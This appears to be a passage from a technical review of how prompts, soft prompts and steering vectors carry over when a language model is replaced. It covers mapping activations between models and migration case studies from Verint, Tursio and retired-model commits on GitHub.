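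*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) states in its abstract that optimized prompts often fail to transfer to another benchmark, and that this persists across different models. Gong and Wen analysed about 20,000 steps from the logs of three optimizers on five models, comparing each prompt with its next version in the same run. These comparisons show which edits helped on which tasks, but they don't show what happens when a finished prompt moves to another model. Of the 60 associations tested between kinds of edits and kinds of tasks, two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both concern tasks that require working through a sequence, where redundant information was associated with lower accuracy and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning with higher accuracy.

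### A steering vector in another model's coordinates

Even two models of equal width have no common coordinates, so padding a steering vector with zeros to match a wider model would not help. Shuffling the 4,096 positions of all of a model's activations in the same way, and rearranging its weights to match, leaves its output unchanged, but a vector fitted to the original model then adds most of its numbers in the wrong places. Nothing in separate training makes two models use the same order. The cosine between a copied vector and one fitted to the new model would typically be around 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is no better than a random direction.

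A fine-tuned model, by contrast, inherits the order of the positions because its training starts from the base model's weights. The nearest evidence comes from soft prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues copied between models of equal width. The copies worked only between a model and its distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Soft prompts moved between RoBERTa-base and its distilled version scored about 40 per cent in either direction, compared with 45 to 46 per cent on their own models. The researchers think this is because the smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's. A common origin was not always enough. Soft prompts from distilled BERT scored 33.7 per cent on BERT-base, but those from BERT-base scored only 11.9 per cent on distilled BERT.

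Replacing the model can weaken a steering vector more than a prompt, because the vector acts in the middle of the model and depends on how the later layers respond. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's approximation, fine-tuning changes the vector's effect from αJ(x)v to αJ′(x)v, where J(x) and J′(x) are the matrices of derivatives for the original and fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning has changed the later layers only a little, the two effects should be close. Heavy fine-tuning on text in a different style could change both the direction that represents the house style and the way later layers use it.

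For unrelated models, one can learn a mapping between activations, much as Lester and colleagues did between embeddings. Run both models on the same texts, record an activation from one layer of each at the end of every text, and fit a matrix W and an offset c so that

h_new(x) ≈ W·h_old(x) + c.

The translated vector is W·v. The offset c drops out because v is a difference between activations. If the old model's activations have 4,096 numbers and the new model's have 5,120, W has about 21 million entries, and determining W and c uniquely takes at least 4,097 texts. The press office's sixteen texts would be far too few, but any text can be used to fit the mapping, not only text in the house style.

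For a mean-difference vector, however, the mapping achieves less than simply starting again. Write e(x) for the error of the mapping on text x. Averaging over the eight pairs gives

v_new = W·v_old + (1/8) Σᵢ [e(bᵢ) − e(aᵢ)],

where v_new is the vector computed directly on the new model. The translated vector W·v_old is therefore the refitted vector with an error added. As long as the office has kept its eight pairs, sixteen passes through the new model give the refitted vector exactly. The layer and the strength have to be chosen again in either case.

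A trained steering vector takes more work to refit, so translating it would save more. Translating it is also riskier, because the mapping is fitted to activations from ordinary text, and gradient descent can produce a vector that points partly in directions where those activations hardly vary. Soft prompts that began as random numbers translated poorly, which suggests that this could be a problem.

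These are predictions, and the results for soft prompts support them only by analogy. Tan and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen doesn't test them, because it used a separate vector for each model.

### Two companies change models

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers customer-service questions from a set of source texts. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its prompt, developed for Claude 3 Haiku, requires an answer in XML, which marks each part of a text with tags, and a flag when the sources contain no answer.

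Verint ran the old prompt on eleven candidate models. It immediately ruled out two open models from OpenAI because they did not follow the XML format. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the researchers added examples of correct output to the prompt. A language model judged whether the remaining models' answers were correct, and the researchers adjusted its verdicts for the errors it made on a sample graded by people. The table shows the change in correct answers relative to Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points with 90 per cent intervals, for the company's own questions and for HotpotQA.

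| Model with the old prompt | Company questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (with format examples) | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for cases that involve processing files. The gains alone don't show that the prompt transferred without loss, because a more capable model could improve on Claude 3 Haiku even with a prompt that suits it badly. Attempts to adapt the prompt to Nova 2 Lite provide better evidence. The researchers ran MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer, with two different scores. The changes below are relative to the old prompt on the same model.

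| Prompt for Nova 2 Lite | Company questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by Amazon's tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, scored by the judge | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Capitals and a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |

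Casey and colleagues conclude that no adapted prompt was significantly better than the old one. This slightly overstates the result, since both MIPROv2 prompts have intervals above zero on the company's questions. But these prompts also made the model decline to answer more often, in 6 to 8 per cent of cases instead of 2, and they did not improve results on HotpotQA, the dataset MIPROv2 had used for training. So the old prompt was only slightly worse than the refitted prompts Verint tried, although a better optimizer might have produced a larger difference.

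Correctness can stay the same while the style changes. With the old prompt, the median answer on HotpotQA was 108.5 words for Claude 3 Haiku, 89.5 for Qwen3-32B, 49 for Nova 2 Lite and 18 for Nova Pro. Verint found shorter answers acceptable. A press office that relied on the old model's defaults for part of its style would have to add instructions wherever the new model's defaults differed.

The company Tursio had more trouble with its search application, which turns questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the application's developers had written the prompts for GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in June 2025. The prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 left out sorting steps that the question only implied and changed column names so that they no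 longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview also produced output in the wrong format, including messages such as "could not find", which the next program could not read.

The developers repaired the prompts by spelling out what GPT-4-32k had inferred. The old instruction for extracting filters from a question was three sentences and some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and what to return when there are no filters. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests. The first migration took a couple of months. Tripathi and colleagues say the procedure they developed during it reduces this to a couple of weeks.

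A 2 per cent failure rate could still warrant months of work, because one question to Tursio triggers 33 calls to a language model on average. If each call failed 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, almost half of all questions would involve at least one failure. This is only an illustration, since the tests may not correspond to single calls. Tursio also passes the model's output to a database, where a misspelt column name makes the query fail, whereas Verint's customers read the answers and can cope with different wording. Where Verint's system did depend on a strict format, the old prompt failed on three of the eleven models.

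The scores of 100 per cent need some caution because Tursio's developers adjusted the old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed the tests, and did the same with the new prompts on GPT-4.1. Part of the drop to 98 per cent could therefore have appeared on GPT-4-32k too if they had tried new questions.

### Retired endpoints and rejected parameters

Applications often break for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happens to open-source software when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retires a model. He searched GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. After correcting for false matches, he estimates that 82 per cent of the migrations to another model came after the shutdown date, when every request to the old model fails regardless of the prompt.

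Switching to a new model doesn't always restore service, because the new model may reject settings the old one accepted, such as a limit on answer length or a non-default temperature. About 7.5 per cent of the commits mention changes to such parameters. Some failures look like bad answers. In one application, an error handler caught the failed request and returned a fixed value, so a tool for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to every photograph. A user might well have blamed the prompt or the new model.

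Only 8 per cent of the commits mention a change to a prompt. This doesn't show how many prompts broke, because some developers may have improved a prompt that still worked, and many would not have noticed one that had become slightly worse, since only 4.5 per cent of the commits mention an evaluation or regression tests. In 93 per cent of the migrations for which Kim had file data, developers replaced the model's name in place and neither had nor added a layer of code for switching between models. The study counts code changes and does not measure output quality before and after.

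Forced retirement mainly affects text prompts. A soft prompt or a steering vector requires access to a model's embeddings or activations, so its user normally has a copy of the weights and can keep running the old model. The closest parallel in Kim's data is software built on a fine-tuned model, which loses its tuned weights when the base model is retired. Migrating this software added a median of 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for applications that only sent prompts.

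### Losses against a refit

We can compare the controlled tests with Tursio's migration by checking the prompt carried over from the old model against one fitted or rewritten for the new model in each case.

| What moved | Task | Score after the move | Score of a refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, copied between unrelated models | Completing facts | Below 5 | 41 to 48 |
| Soft prompt, translated | Judging film reviews (chance is 50) | 65 to 80 | 92 to 96 |
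| Token string from BERT-base | Completing facts, thirteen models | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| Optimized readable prompt | Questions about images | 71.5 to 73.1 | 75.0 |
| Handwritten prompt | Database queries at Tursio, GPT-4.1 | 98 | 100 |

The evidence that soft prompts fail is strong, because two independent studies found very large losses, although both used small models. Token strings lose a moderate amount on average, but this result comes from one task, one search method and models from before 2021. Readable prompts usually keep most of their effect, with exceptions such as the "chat" prompts in *APO-DD*, and the failures that companies report often involve the output format. The last three rows could easily change order on another task, since the experiments used different models and data.

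All of these prompts were fitted to far more than eight examples. The token strings had hundreds of facts per relation, and Liu and colleagues used 150 training examples. With fewer examples, more prompts fit equally well, and more of those may depend on quirks of the old model. The press office's losses could therefore be larger, but showing this would require an experiment that varies both the number of fitted examples and the model.
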